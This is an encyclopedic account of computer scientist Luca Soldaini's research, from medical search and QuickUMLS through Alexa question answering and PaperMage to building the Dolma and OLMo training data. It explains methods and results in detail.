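# Luca Soldaini's career: medical search, question answering and open language models

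## Career in outline and doctoral research on medical search

Luca Soldaini is a computer scientist who works on language models and information retrieval, the study of how to find and rank documents that answer a query. They defended a doctoral thesis on medical search at Georgetown University in spring 2018 and then joined Amazon Alexa as an applied scientist, according to the Georgetown University Information Retrieval Lab. There they worked on question answering and rose to senior applied scientist, according to the speaker biography in the University of Edinburgh's *Friday, 5th July* (2024). In 2022 they moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, where they and Kyle Lo led the team that built the training data for the open Olmo language models. By May 2026 both had left Ai2 for Microsoft's Superintelligence team.

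A search engine keeps an index, a table of which documents contain which words. When a query comes in, the engine looks up each word, scores every matching document and sorts the documents by score. In the classic formulas, a document scores higher if a query word appears in it often and in few other documents, so in the query "pain in the pancreas", "pancreas" counts most. Commercial engines add other signals, such as links and past clicks, and newer ones use neural networks to compare texts by meaning. Plain word matching gives a low score to a page that explains a condition well but under another name, a problem that comes up throughout Soldaini's early work.

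A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which it processes as tokens, usually words or parts of words. During training it repeatedly predicts the next token, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. The large body of text used in this first stage is called the pretraining data. Developers tune the model to follow instructions afterwards. Soldaini's doctoral research predates large language models and used mostly dictionaries, query logs and word counts.

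### Two groups of searchers

Soldaini's dissertation, *The Knowledge and Language Gap in Medical Information Seeking* (2018), concerns the difficulties patients and clinicians have in searching for medical information. Patients lack the expert vocabulary, so they type "acid reflux" where an authoritative page may use "gastroesophageal reflux disease". Clinicians have the vocabulary, but they often start from a long case note, which a search engine built for a few keywords handles poorly.

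Nazli Goharian, the associate director of Georgetown's Information Retrieval Lab, supervised the work. Georgetown's page on her also lists two of Soldaini's regular co-authors among her doctoral students: Andrew Yates, who finished in 2016, and Arman Cohan, who finished in 2018. Cohan went straight to Ai2, four years before Soldaini joined. Ophir Frieder, also of the Georgetown lab, co-wrote several of the papers, and Elad Yom-Tov, of Microsoft Research in Israel, joined them for the work on patients' queries.

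### Query clarification

To help patients, the group added one expert term to a layperson's query before it reached the search engine. Soldaini, Yates and colleagues (2016) called this query clarification in *Enhancing web search in the medical domain via query clarification*. It is a form of query reformulation, which means automatically rewriting a query to get better search results. They put their system in front of Bing, and it needs very little computation per query because it relies on tables prepared in advance.

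The tables link lay expressions to expert ones, and Soldaini and colleagues compared three of them:

- Behavioral came from Yahoo search logs of 2010. It links 195 symptoms to the searches that most often led people to click on the Wikipedia pages about them, along with word pairs that often occur close together in search results for the symptoms. Medical professionals checked the list and found 88% of the terms appropriate.
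- MedSyn drew on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a very large medical vocabulary from the US National Library of Medicine, and on drug reviews.
- DBpedia used Wikipedia's redirects. Anyone who looks up "acid reflux" there lands on the page for gastroesophageal reflux disease, so the two count as synonyms.

A table often lists several expert terms for one expression. The system then picks the term most typical of medical writing, which it estimates by the share of Wikipedia pages containing the term that are about health. The group counted a page as about health if its information box contained medical identification codes, which gave 24,654 health pages out of about 2.8 million. The system never adds more than one term, since each addition risks pulling the search away from what the person meant. If two expressions in a query both have expert equivalents, the system uses the equivalent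 of the longer expression.

For the query "excessive burping", MedSyn supplied "eructation". The other two tables supplied "belching", which is hardly a specialist's word.

To test the idea, the group sampled 50 queries from the 500 most common health queries that Americans typed into Bing in November 2013. For each query, they wrote a four-option multiple-choice question meant to require reading at least one of the retrieved pages. They recruited 80 lay workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 12 freelance medical experts. Each participant saw the original query, the question and a list of ten results. The list mixed results from two versions of the query, with a coin flip deciding which version's result came first at each rank. Participants had to open at least one link before the answers appeared, and they could not change the query. The version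 that drew more of a participant's clicks counted as that participant's preference.

| Version of the query | Expressions in the table | Correct answers when lay users preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 63.2% |
| Behavioral | 593 | 67.8% |
| MedSyn | 6,760 | 64.7% |
| DBpedia | 64,652 | 64.2% |

The headline gain of "up to 7%" is a relative increase from 63.2% to 67.8%, or 4.6 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but each percentage counts only the sessions in which the participant clicked more results from that version than from its rival. Because participants' own clicks determined which sessions were counted, the figures do not compare one group that received clarified results with another that did not, and some of the gap could reflect differences in who clicked on which results.

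Behavioral, the smallest table, did best, even though DBpedia contains nearly all of its expressions. The two tables produced the same query 74% of the time, so any difference in their results comes from about 13 of the 50 queries, which is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Judged by clicks over all questions, lay users liked MedSyn's results best, the unmodified query's second best and Behavioral's least. On the questions they answered correctly, Behavioral and MedSyn tied for first. Users apparently favored the unmodified results more when they went on to answer wrongly, which is a good reason to measure answers as well as clicks.

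Since no table was best for every query, the group also trained a classifier to choose one for each query, and they report a 12% increase in correct answers with it. The medical experts, who compared only MedSyn with the original queries, preferred the originals. This fits the theory, because someone who already knows the right words has less to gain from a system that supplies them. Clarified queries also led people to more sites certified by the Health On the Net Foundation, which checks health websites for reliability, and lay users who opened such sites were 7.7% more likely to answer correctly.

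### From case notes to queries

The Bing queries in that study averaged 2.6 words. A clinician's case note can run to a paragraph or more, with the patient's age, history, complaints and test results, and most of those words are useless for finding literature. A search engine that matches words still uses them, so "woman", "admitted" and "yesterday" all pull in articles unrelated to the illness.

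The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) took up this problem in 2014. TREC is an annual evaluation in which research teams run their search systems on the same collection and queries. For this task, teams received short case reports and had to find medical articles that would help a physician make a diagnosis, choose a test or decide on a treatment. Soldaini, Cohan, Yates, Goharian and Frieder took part with the paper *Query Reformulation for Clinical Decision Support Search* (2014).

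Pseudo-relevance feedback is a standard way to reformulate a query. The system runs the query once, assumes that the top results are relevant, and searches again with prominent words from those results added. Soldaini and colleagues judged the method unsuitable for laypeople's queries, because a badly worded query may return poor documents and the system would then add words from those documents to the search. Case notes are wordy, but professionals write them and they usually contain the right terms. For these notes, the Georgetown group did use feedback, with a filter that kept only the medical terms. They developed the approach in papers at the European Conference on Information Retrieval in 2015 and in the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* in 2017. In the later paper, they also tried a neural network that learned how to reformulate a note.

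### QuickUMLS

Work on medical text often requires finding the medical terms in free prose and linking each one to an entry in a standard vocabulary. Two established tools, MetaMap and cTAKES, already did this. *Improving Broad-Coverage Medical Entity Linking with Semantic Type Prediction and Large-Scale Datasets* (2020) describes MetaMap as a tool built for indexing scientific literature that uses a good deal of linguistic analysis, and cTAKES as a dictionary look-up system built for clinical text. MetaMap was slow, which matters when processing millions of documents.

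Soldaini and Goharian wrote QuickUMLS as a fast alternative. They presented it in July 2016 at a workshop in Pisa with 27 participants (Goeuriot, Bedrick and colleagues, 2016, *Report on the SIGIR 2016 Workshop on Medical Information Retrieval (MedIR)*). The tool is unsupervised, so nobody has to label example texts to train it. The medspacy project maintains an updated version.

Once the user has installed UMLS, QuickUMLS turns the UMLS list of concept names into a searchable database, which takes 5 to 30 minutes. Given a text, the tool takes phrases of up to five tokens as candidates. In "The ulna has dislocated posteriorly", for instance, "ulna" and "dislocated posteriorly" are both candidates. Simple syntax rules remove some candidates, and the tool then looks for concept names spelled similarly to each remaining phrase. It uses a matching algorithm called CPMerge, which goes directly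 to the names that share enough short letter sequences with the phrase, because comparing the phrase with every name in the database would be very slow.

To measure closeness, QuickUMLS by default uses the Jaccard similarity, the number of letter sequences that two strings share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both together. Take sequences of three letters and the misspelling "diabetis":

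- "diabetes" gives dia, iab, abe, bet, ete, tes
- "diabetis" gives dia, iab, abe, bet, eti, tis

The two words share four of eight distinct sequences, so their similarity is 0.5, and QuickUMLS would reject the match at its default threshold of 0.7. A single wrong letter near the end of a short word is enough to prevent a match. An extra repeated letter lowers the similarity less. The documentation's sample sentence contains "diarrrhea", with three r's, which shares six of seven distinct sequences with the correct spelling, for a similarity of 0.86. Users can lower the threshold to catch more misspellings, but this also produces more false matches.

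Finally, the tool discards concepts of unwanted types (a user might ask only for diseases) and, where matches overlap, keeps either the closest or the longest. For each remaining match, it returns the concept's UMLS identifier, its type and the similarity score. The tool doesn't compare meanings, so it can link "heart attack" to the same concept as "myocardial infarction" only because UMLS lists both names.

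The same year, Hassanzadeh, Nguyen and Koopman of the Australian research agency CSIRO independently tested QuickUMLS and three other tools on 99 hospital documents in which experts had marked every disorder. They published the results in *Evaluation of Medical Concept Annotation Systems on Clinical Records* (2016). They measured precision, the share of a tool's findings that were right, and recall, the share of the experts' findings that the tool caught. F1 combines the two in one number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high. They ran QuickUMLS with its default threshold of 0.7 and default window of five tokens.

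| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 when given the experts' phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMap | 0.565 | 0.628 | 0.595 | 0.732 |
| QuickUMLS | 0.514 | 0.620 | 0.562 | 0.741 |
| NCBO Annotator | 0.636 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.505 |
| Ontoserver | – | – | – | 0.743 |

On whole documents, QuickUMLS came second to MetaMap, with almost the same recall and somewhat more false alarms. The last column shows the results when Hassanzadeh and colleagues gave each tool the exact phrases that experts had marked, so that it only had to name the concept. On this task, QuickUMLS scored slightly higher than MetaMap and had the best recall of the four tools, 0.689. Its matching by spelling was as good as MetaMap's more complex processing. A good part of its lower score on whole documents therefore came from identifying which phrases were disorders, which was difficult for every tool in the test.

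The comparison covered only disorders and did not include cTAKES. It also did not measure speed, which was the reason for building QuickUMLS. Still, scoring within about 0.03 of MetaMap is a good result for a tool that needs no training data.

### Support forums and self-harm

In 2018 Soldaini, Cohan, Goharian and others studied a different kind of health text, posts on online forums where people at risk of self-harm look for support. These forums can help people through a crisis, but they can also make harmful behavior seem normal. The researchers collected threads in which a distressed user posted and other members replied, then trained a classifier to predict from each thread whether the user was better or worse off after the exchange.

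The best version reached a macro-F1 of 0.69. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. It is a fair measure here because a classifier that always predicts the more common of two outcomes cannot score above 0.5, however unbalanced the data are. A score of 0.69 therefore means that the threads contain information that helps predict how the user will fare. The classifier still makes many mistakes, and the score does not show how many people in danger it marked as safe, which is the number a forum moderator would most want to know. Nor does the score show that the replies caused the change, since a user's state may shift for reasons that never appear in the thread.

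## Question answering at Amazon and scientific text at Semantic Scholar

Soldaini worked on open-domain question answering at Amazon Alexa until 2022. "Open-domain" means people can ask about anything, so the system has to find the answer in a very large collection of documents. A voice assistant has to pick one answer to read aloud, while a web search engine can show ten links.

Soldaini's main co-author there was Alessandro Moschitti, also of Alexa. Soldaini's author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, lists eight papers they wrote together, all from 2020 to 2022. Soldaini also worked on turning requests such as "play some jazz" into structured commands. In *Don't Parse, Generate!* (2020), Rongali, Soldaini and colleagues did this with a neural network that generates the command piece by piece.

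### The Cascade Transformer

Most of Soldaini's work with Moschitti was on answer sentence selection, which means ranking sentences from documents by how well each answers a question. A search engine retrieves documents, the system splits them into sentences, and a model estimates the probability that each sentence is a correct answer. The assistant then reads out the highest-scoring sentence.

By 2020 the best models for this were transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer refines the numerical representation of every token using the others. The model reads the question together with one candidate, so it has to run once per candidate, and a question can have hundreds. Most of them are obviously wrong, but the standard method uses as much computation on each of these as on a good sentence.

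Soldaini and Moschitti (2020), in *The Cascade Transformer*, added small classifiers partway up the stack. They used a 12-layer model and placed classifiers after layers 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Each of the first four scores the remaining candidates and drops the weakest, and the survivors continue from where they are, so the system never repeats a layer. If 100 candidates enter and each of these classifiers drops 30% of what remains, the work comes to:

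| Layers | Candidates | Candidates × layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 100 | 400 |
| 5–6 | 70 | 140 |
| 7–8 | 49 | 98 |
| 9–10 | 34.3 | 68.6 |
| 11–12 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| Total | | 754.6 |

Running all 100 candidates through all 12 layers would take 1,200 layer computations, so the cascade saves 37%. The real system can only drop whole sentences, so it rounds down the number it drops, which brings the total to 758 and hardly changes the saving.

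The cascade saves computation only because it reuses layers. Five separate models with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers, run in sequence with the same 30% rule, would each start again from the raw text. The total would then be about 1,843 layer computations, 53% more than for the single full model.

For each small batch of training examples, Soldaini and Moschitti picked one of the five classifiers at random and used its errors to adjust every layer below it. When they used each classifier's errors to adjust only its own section of the network, the later classifiers got worse as the early ones improved.

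They tested the cascade on two large datasets. ASNQ, which Moschitti and two other researchers had built from Google's Natural Questions, has about 400 candidate sentences per question. The other, an internal set of anonymized questions to Alexa, has about 100 per question. The table gives the share of questions for which the top-ranked sentence was correct.

| Model | Computation | ASNQ | Alexa questions |
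|---|---|---|---|
| Full 12-layer model | baseline | 52.1% | 67.5% |
| Cascade, dropping 30% | −37% | 52.9% | 66.2% |
| Cascade, dropping 40% | −45% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| Cascade, dropping 50% | −51% | 52.4% | 62.4% |
| Ordinary 6-layer model | −50% | 47.2% | 56.1% |

At 30%, the cascade did slightly better than the full model on ASNQ and slightly worse on the Alexa test set, where the loss was about six of 440 questions. It beat a smaller model, the obvious alternative for halving computation, by more than five points on both datasets.

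Used alone on ASNQ, the classifier after layer 4 ranked a correct sentence first for only 10.2% of questions. But it only has to identify the worst 30% of the candidates, which is much easier.

Soldaini and Moschitti dropped a fixed share of candidates, instead of all those below a certain score, so they would know in advance how many remained at each layer and could plan memory use. In their example, hardware that holds 84 candidates at a time could take 128 with the cascade, because the average across the layers is about 80. That looks optimistic, since the first four layers would still have to hold all 128.

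The cascade throws away some correct sentences. On the Alexa questions, mean average precision, a measure that rewards placing every correct sentence near the top, fell from 58.0 to 55.7 at a 30% drop rate and to 50.2 at 50%. This matters little for an assistant that reads out one sentence, but more for a system that needs several good ones.

A model that scores sentences one at a time also lacks the context to identify "he" in a sentence such as "He died in 1727." In *Modeling Context in Answer Sentence Selection Systems on a Latency Budget* (2021), Han, Soldaini and Moschitti gave the model a few related sentences from the same document along with each candidate. This raised accuracy by 6% to 11% over the best models without context, with little added delay.

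### Writing an answer from several sentences

A correct sentence can still be a bad reply if it doesn't sound like something a person would say. When asked what year Isaac Newton died, a leading selection model returned a sentence that gives his dates of birth and death in brackets and describes him as an English physicist and mathematician.

In *Answer Generation for Retrieval-based Question Answering Systems*, Hsu, Lind and colleagues (2021) added a final step in which a language model writes the answer. Soldaini and Moschitti were co-authors, and Chao-Chun Hsu did the work as an intern at Alexa. Their system, GenQA, ranks the candidate sentences as before, then gives the question and the top five sentences to the model, which writes a new sentence. For the Newton question, it produced "Isaac Newton died in 1727."

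The training data made a large difference. The best results came from a public dataset of 182,000 Bing queries with answers that people wrote from search results. Training on Amazon's own selection data gave a smaller gain, because the target answers were sentences copied from web pages and the model learned to imitate them.

Hsu and colleagues had Amazon employees from outside the research group judge the answers without knowing which system had produced them. An answer counted as correct only if it was true, sounded natural and made sense on its own. GenQA beat the selection model by more than 20 percentage points on two public datasets, and by up to 32. On Amazon's internal test questions, the two best versions improved accuracy by about 20% in relative terms.

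True but clumsy sentences also failed the test, a standard that suits a voice assistant. The 32-point gain over the selection model therefore reflects both truth and style, and the study does not separate the two. Each answer also had only one judge.

GenQA worked from the selection model's top five sentences. At least one of them was a good answer for 99.2% of the questions in WikiQA, a set of Bing queries paired with Wikipedia sentences, and for 87.9% of those in ASNQ. GenQA could therefore often give a good answer even when the selection model ranked the wrong sentence first. Its answers averaged 14 tokens, compared with 30 to 40 for the selected sentences.

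The less accurate version of the model scored higher on BLEU, a common automatic measure that counts how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference answer. The model scored 40.8 on BLEU and improved accuracy by 5.3% when trained on Amazon's selection data, compared with 20.2 and 19.9% when trained on human-written answers.

Generating an answer also risks stating something that no document supports. A selected sentence comes from a document that the user can look up, but a generated one can combine several documents with whatever the model learned in training, and it may sound just as confident when it has no support. When asked how a water pump works, GenQA generated the answer "a water pump is a device that moves fluids by mechanical action". The closest of its five source sentences defined pumps in general. Applying that definition to water pumps is safe, but the same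 kind of inference can produce an error.

Hsu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they compared two base models. BART tended to copy its sources whole, while a version of T5 combined them more freely but invented more content. They reported that tuning largely removed the inventions, but gave no rate. Their judges checked whether an answer was true, but not whether the five sentences supported it.

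*Knowledge Transfer from Answer Ranking to Answer Generation* (Gabburo, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2022) trained a generator without human-written answers, which are expensive to collect. The generator learned to produce the sentence that a selection model ranked first, using the next few sentences as sources. It outperformed a version trained on human-written answers. *Cross-Lingual Open-Domain Question Answering with Answer Sentence Generation* (Muller, Soldaini and colleagues, 2022) extended GenQA to Arabic, Bengali, Japanese and Russian as well as English, and let it use passages in languages other than the question's. The extended system beat sentence selection in all five languages, and in three of them it also beat generators that used only passages in the question's language.

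### Semantic Scholar and Kyle Lo

In 2022 Soldaini joined Ai2's Semantic Scholar team, which runs a free search engine for research papers. Kyle Lo, a research scientist on the team, became one of Soldaini's closest collaborators. The ACL Anthology lists 11 papers Soldaini wrote with Lo and 12 with Arman Cohan, a colleague since Georgetown.

Lo has a master's degree in statistics from the University of Washington and had helped create several widely used resources for scientific text, according to NISO's *Kyle Lo*. S2ORC is a large collection of machine-readable open-access papers that later supplied text for training Olmo. CORD-19 gathered research on COVID-19 during the pandemic. SciBERT is a language model trained on scientific papers at a time when most language models were trained mainly on books, news and Wikipedia.

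Some of their joint papers addressed problems like those Soldaini had worked on at Amazon. A sentence quoted from a research paper is often hard to follow by itself, much like an answer sentence taken from a web page. In *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) used language models to rewrite such passages so that readers could understand them without the rest of the paper. They split the task into three steps: writing the questions a reader would have, answering them from the paper, and rewriting the passage with the answers. The models rewrote well but struggled to write and answer the questions.

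### PaperMage

A PDF file stores characters and their positions on a page. It often doesn't record which characters form a word, where a paragraph continues after a column break, or whether a line belongs to the main text or a footnote. A program that reads the characters in order may put a figure caption in the middle of a sentence.

Lo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *PaperMage*, presented an open-source toolkit for recovering this structure. It works in stages:

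1. A parser extracts the tokens and the box that each one occupies on the page, and another tool makes an image of every page.
2. Separate models label parts of the document. Some work on the image and find figures and tables, while others work on the text and find titles, authors or sentences.
3. The toolkit stores each kind of label as a layer over the same text, with the position of every item in both the text and the page image.

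The shared positions let a programmer combine the layers. One line of code can select all paragraphs that don't overlap with a footnote, or find the words inside a rectangle a reader has drawn on the page. Before this, a researcher could need hundreds of lines of code to combine an image model with a text model.

Lo and colleagues compared PaperMage's default settings with Grobid, an established program for the same task. Each system had to label every token as part of a title, caption, footnote or other category. On the categories for which Grobid reports positions, PaperMage's default model, I-VILA, had an average F1 of 93.7 out of 100, and the better version of Grobid had 78.9. Across all categories the scores were 92.7 and 39.1, but that gap is misleading because Grobid does not report positions for many of them. I-VILA and the test set both came from an earlier paper by some of the same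 researchers, which may have favored I-VILA. The comparison also tests only one model inside PaperMage, not the toolkit's main contribution, which is letting researchers swap models in and out.

Lo started the project with Zejiang Shen and led it. Lo and Soldaini later rewrote most of the core library and the code that connects the models, and they added ready-made combinations of models so users could process a paper in one step. By the end of 2023, Semantic Scholar was using PaperMage to process millions of PDFs. *Collage* (2024), a tool for extracting information from scientific papers, uses PaperMage to represent documents but replaces its sentence splitter and adds Grobid to group paragraphs into sections.

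Lo and colleagues presented PaperMage in the system demonstrations track of EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, in Singapore in December 2023. It won a best paper award, according to the Semantic Reader Project's *The Semantic Reader Open Research Platform*.

### Query expansion and FollowIR

Soldaini also kept working on search, now often with the researcher Orion Weller. At Georgetown, Soldaini had added terms from tables and the top search results to queries. Language models offered a new source of terms, since they can write a plausible paragraph about a query, which the system adds to the query before searching. They can also write text to add to the documents being searched. Adding text to either queries or documents is called expansion.

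*When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* (Weller, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 expansion techniques with 24 retrieval models on 12 datasets. Soldaini was the last of the seven authors. Expansion helped weak retrieval models and generally hurt strong ones. After reading through the errors, Weller and colleagues argue that the added text can bring in relevant documents that the query would have missed but also adds noise. A strong model finds most of those documents anyway, so it gains little, and the noise makes it harder to tell the best documents from the merely related ones. They recommend expansion for weaker models, or when the documents or queries differ greatly in format from the model's training data. The pattern resembles the Georgetown finding that medical experts preferred the results of their original queries.

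People often want to specify more than a short query allows, for example that a search should exclude articles about animal studies. In *FollowIR*, Weller, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether retrieval models can use such instructions. They used three collections from TREC, an evaluation Soldaini had taken part in as a student. They gave the models the detailed descriptions of what counts as relevant that TREC's organizers write for each query to guide the people who judge the documents.

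Existing models mostly treated the instructions as a source of more keywords, so "ignore articles about animal studies" could lead them to return those articles. They also had trouble with long descriptions. Models could learn to do better, since the group's own model, FollowIR-7B, improved significantly after training on examples with instructions. Soldaini later noted on their homepage that the work had grown to include multilingual systems.

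### OpenScholar

OpenScholar answers scientific questions by retrieving passages from 45 million open-access papers and citing the ones it uses. Asai, He and colleagues (2026) described the system in *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models*, a *Nature* paper with 28 authors, including Lo and Soldaini. They found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, invented 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

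The smallest version of OpenScholar, with 8 billion parameters, gave answers that were 5% more correct than GPT-4o's. Experts preferred its answers to ones written by other experts 51% of the time. That figure rose to 70% when OpenScholar used GPT-4o as its model, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone.

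## Building the training data for Ai2's open language models

Olmo started as a side project. In the fall of 2022, a few Ai2 researchers sent the chip maker AMD a proposal to train Bloom, an existing open model, on another 300 billion tokens. AMD replied only after ChatGPT came out, and by then the researchers wanted to build their own model. Soldaini dates the start of the project to February 2, 2023, when 40 or 50 researchers spent half a day discussing what Ai2 could build. Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld gave this account on Interconnects, a podcast by their colleague Nathan Lambert.

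The Ai2 group would gladly have used someone else's data. The makers of Falcon, another open model, released a sample of theirs, but it was too small for the two trillion tokens the group planned to train on. So the group began downloading web pages in March 2023 and finished the first version of its own dataset, Dolma, around the end of June.

### The data team

Lambert introduces Lo and Soldaini as the data leads and Groeneveld as the training lead. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) write in *Dolma* that Lo and Soldaini led the work on the first dataset and took part in all of it, from discussions with lawyers to programming and experiments. They credit Soldaini with developing the language filter and working with others on the filters for quality and personal data.

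Groeneveld, Jesse Dodge and Iz Beltagy led the Olmo project as a whole. Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah Smith, who also work at the University of Washington, advised on strategy and recruiting, as did Luke Zettlemoyer. Smith came up with the name Dolma, short for "Data for Open Language Models' Appetite".

Soldaini's homepage listed them as lead research scientist on the Olmo team in June 2025 and still did in February 2026.

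### From web crawl to training text

Dolma contains about three trillion tokens of English text, 81% of them from web pages. The rest is code from GitHub, Reddit posts, research papers, public-domain books, and Wikipedia. The research papers came from peS2o, a dataset that Soldaini and Lo had made from S2ORC, Lo's earlier collection. The team wanted to match what was known about the data behind commercial models, but left out Books3, a collection of books that was already the subject of copyright lawsuits.

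The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive, and needed the most cleaning. The team first used a small, fast classifier to estimate how likely each page was to be in English, and kept pages that scored at least 0.5. This removed 61.7% of the data. The same software removed frequently repeated paragraphs, mostly page headers and navigation menus. Together, these steps reduced the data from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7.

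Deduplication then removed 53.2% of the remaining documents because they were extra copies of the same web address. It also removed 14.9% of those left, which were empty or had exactly the same text as another page.

The team filtered for quality with simple rules instead of a trained classifier. Most came from DeepMind's work on its Gopher language model. The Gopher rules drop a page if, for example, it has fewer than 50 words, more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or it contains fewer than two of eight common words such as "the" and "with". These rules flagged 15% of the text. Another rule flagged 23% because its lines didn't end in punctuation.

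To remove toxic text from Dolma, the team trained two classifiers on forum comments that people had labeled, one for hateful and one for obscene language, and deleted every sentence that scored above 0.4. They also tried a far stricter threshold of 0.0004. Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better, but the stricter threshold removed 29% to 35% of the text instead of 5.5% to 7.3%. The team used 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left Dolma short of its target of two to three trillion tokens. They planned to start from more web pages in later versions so that they could filter more and still have enough text.

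Software that uses a language model to find personal data would have been too slow at this scale, so the team searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses by their typical patterns. This method misses names and home addresses. They replaced each match with a placeholder on pages with up to five matches and deleted pages with six or more. Finally, they removed the 18.7% of paragraphs that were repeats, such as an author's standard byline.

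### How a Bloom filter finds a repeated paragraph

To recognize repeated paragraphs, a program needs a record of those it has already processed, but keeping billions of paragraphs in memory is impractical. Groeneveld wrote a Bloom filter that stores only a few bits per paragraph.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits, all initially 0, with several hash functions. Each hash function turns a text into a seemingly random position in the row, always the same one for the same text. For every paragraph, the program computes the positions and checks the bits there. If any bit is 0, the paragraph must be new, since an earlier copy would have set them all to 1. The program then keeps the paragraph and sets its bits to 1. If all the bits are already 1, the program treats the paragraph as a repeat and deletes it.

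The program can mistakenly delete a new paragraph if earlier paragraphs have already set all its bits. Suppose there are three hash functions. Paragraph A sets bits 2, 7 and 11, and paragraph B sets bits 4, 7 and 14. If the hash functions then map a new paragraph, C, to bits 2, 4 and 14, the program deletes C because all three bits are already 1.

With *m* bits, *k* hash functions and *n* paragraphs already stored, the chance of mistaking a new paragraph for a repeat is roughly (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*. At 10 bits per paragraph and 7 hash functions, it is about 0.8%. At 20 bits and 14 functions, it is about 0.007%, or one new paragraph in 15,000. Losing so few does little harm to a training set, though it can leave a gap in the middle of a document. The method finds only exact repeats, so a paragraph with one changed comma gets through.

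### Testing how much code to include

Soldaini and colleagues tested many of their choices by training models of about one billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens, changing one thing about the data each time. In one experiment, led by Ben Bogin, they varied the share of computer code and then tested the models on bAbI (simple reasoning puzzles), WebNLG (turning structured facts into sentences) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems).

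| Task | No code | 5% code | 15% code |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 0.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| WebNLG | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| GSM8K, answering directly | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, writing a short Python program | 11.8 | 14.2 | 14.7 |

Raising the share of code in the training data from zero to 5% helped on every task that the models could do at all, including two that involve no programming. Raising it from 5% to 15% clearly helped only on WebNLG. On the other two tasks, the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The team trained only one model for each mixture, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Code makes up 13% of Dolma.

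Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that choices suited to a one-billion-parameter model may be wrong for a larger one. Training large models to test every choice would have cost too much.

They also searched Dolma for the test questions researchers use to evaluate models, a check outsiders can't run on a model whose training data is secret. Dolma contained six complete test sets, and many of the copies came from GitHub, where people store them alongside their code. The team left the affected tests out of its own evaluation.

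### Whose pages the filters remove

Filters also determine whose writing a model learns from. Soldaini co-authored *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which studied this effect. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to identify each site's topic and location and its owner's occupation. They then ran ten common filters on one other page from each site.

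The Gopher rules, which Dolma uses, removed 47% of pages from fashion sites but only 19% from legal sites. Many pages in the topics that filters scored lowest list product names and specifications, and sites that use mostly pictures have little text for the filters to score.

Classifiers' scores varied more by occupation. One classifier, modeled on the filter for GPT-3, scores a page by how much it resembles Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users link to. When Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, they lost 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. They argue that some of these "quality" classifiers select for topic. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored lower, though the effect was small.

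One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of those pages mix English with another language, and others are in English but contain many local names, which the filter misclassifies as foreign text. The language filters still gave Asian sites the lowest scores when the researchers controlled for topic.

Unexpectedly, the filters kept individuals' pages slightly more often than organizations', and a country's wealth made no significant difference. Removing a page isn't always bad, since some owners would rather not have their pages used to train models. The study tested each filter alone, while a real pipeline combines several.

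Dolma avoided part of the problem by not using a quality classifier. Its makers also tested their language filter on a collection of English from nine countries, and the filter kept every document. This was a fairly easy test, because local experts had compiled the collection and it contains little that resembles a bilingual online shop. *AboutMe* can't show what the filter removes, because it includes only pages that had already passed the same 0.5 threshold.

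### OLMo 2 and a second stage of training

For the next generation of models, the team did use data filtered by a quality classifier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 3.9 trillion tokens, 95% of them from DCLM, a public web dataset that keeps the highest-scoring pages. Dolma supplied the research papers and Wikipedia.

They also divided training into two stages, as Ai2 (2024) had done for an earlier model that spring. The first and much longer stage used the general mix. The second stage, called mid-training, took 5% to 10% of the computation and used the best web pages, papers, question-and-answer data and a large amount of synthetic math. During this stage, the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model, fell steadily to zero.

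The team built a pool of about 843 billion tokens for mid-training and drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from it. They mid-trained the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters, three times on 50 billion tokens, in a different order each time, and averaged the three resulting models.

They ran small trials to decide whether a dataset belonged in the pool. In each trial, they trained a partly trained model a little further on the candidate data mixed with web text and measured the change. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used 5 billion of the 10.7 billion tokens in the OLMo 2 math data. The model's score rose by 38.2 points on GSM8K and by 10.4 points on MATH, a harder test.

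Those gains are relative to the model before the trial, so they include whatever it would have gained from more training on any data. The math data was also designed for GSM8K and included its practice problems. A later dataset of multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from Reddit discussions, allows a fairer comparison. Adding it raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 3 points above that of an equally long trial with only web pages.

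### Sorting pages by topic and format

A dataset like DCLM contains an enormous number of web pages with no description of what they cover. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), with Soldaini as last author, introduced WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. The researchers used a very large language model to label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate it, because running the large model on the whole web would cost too much.

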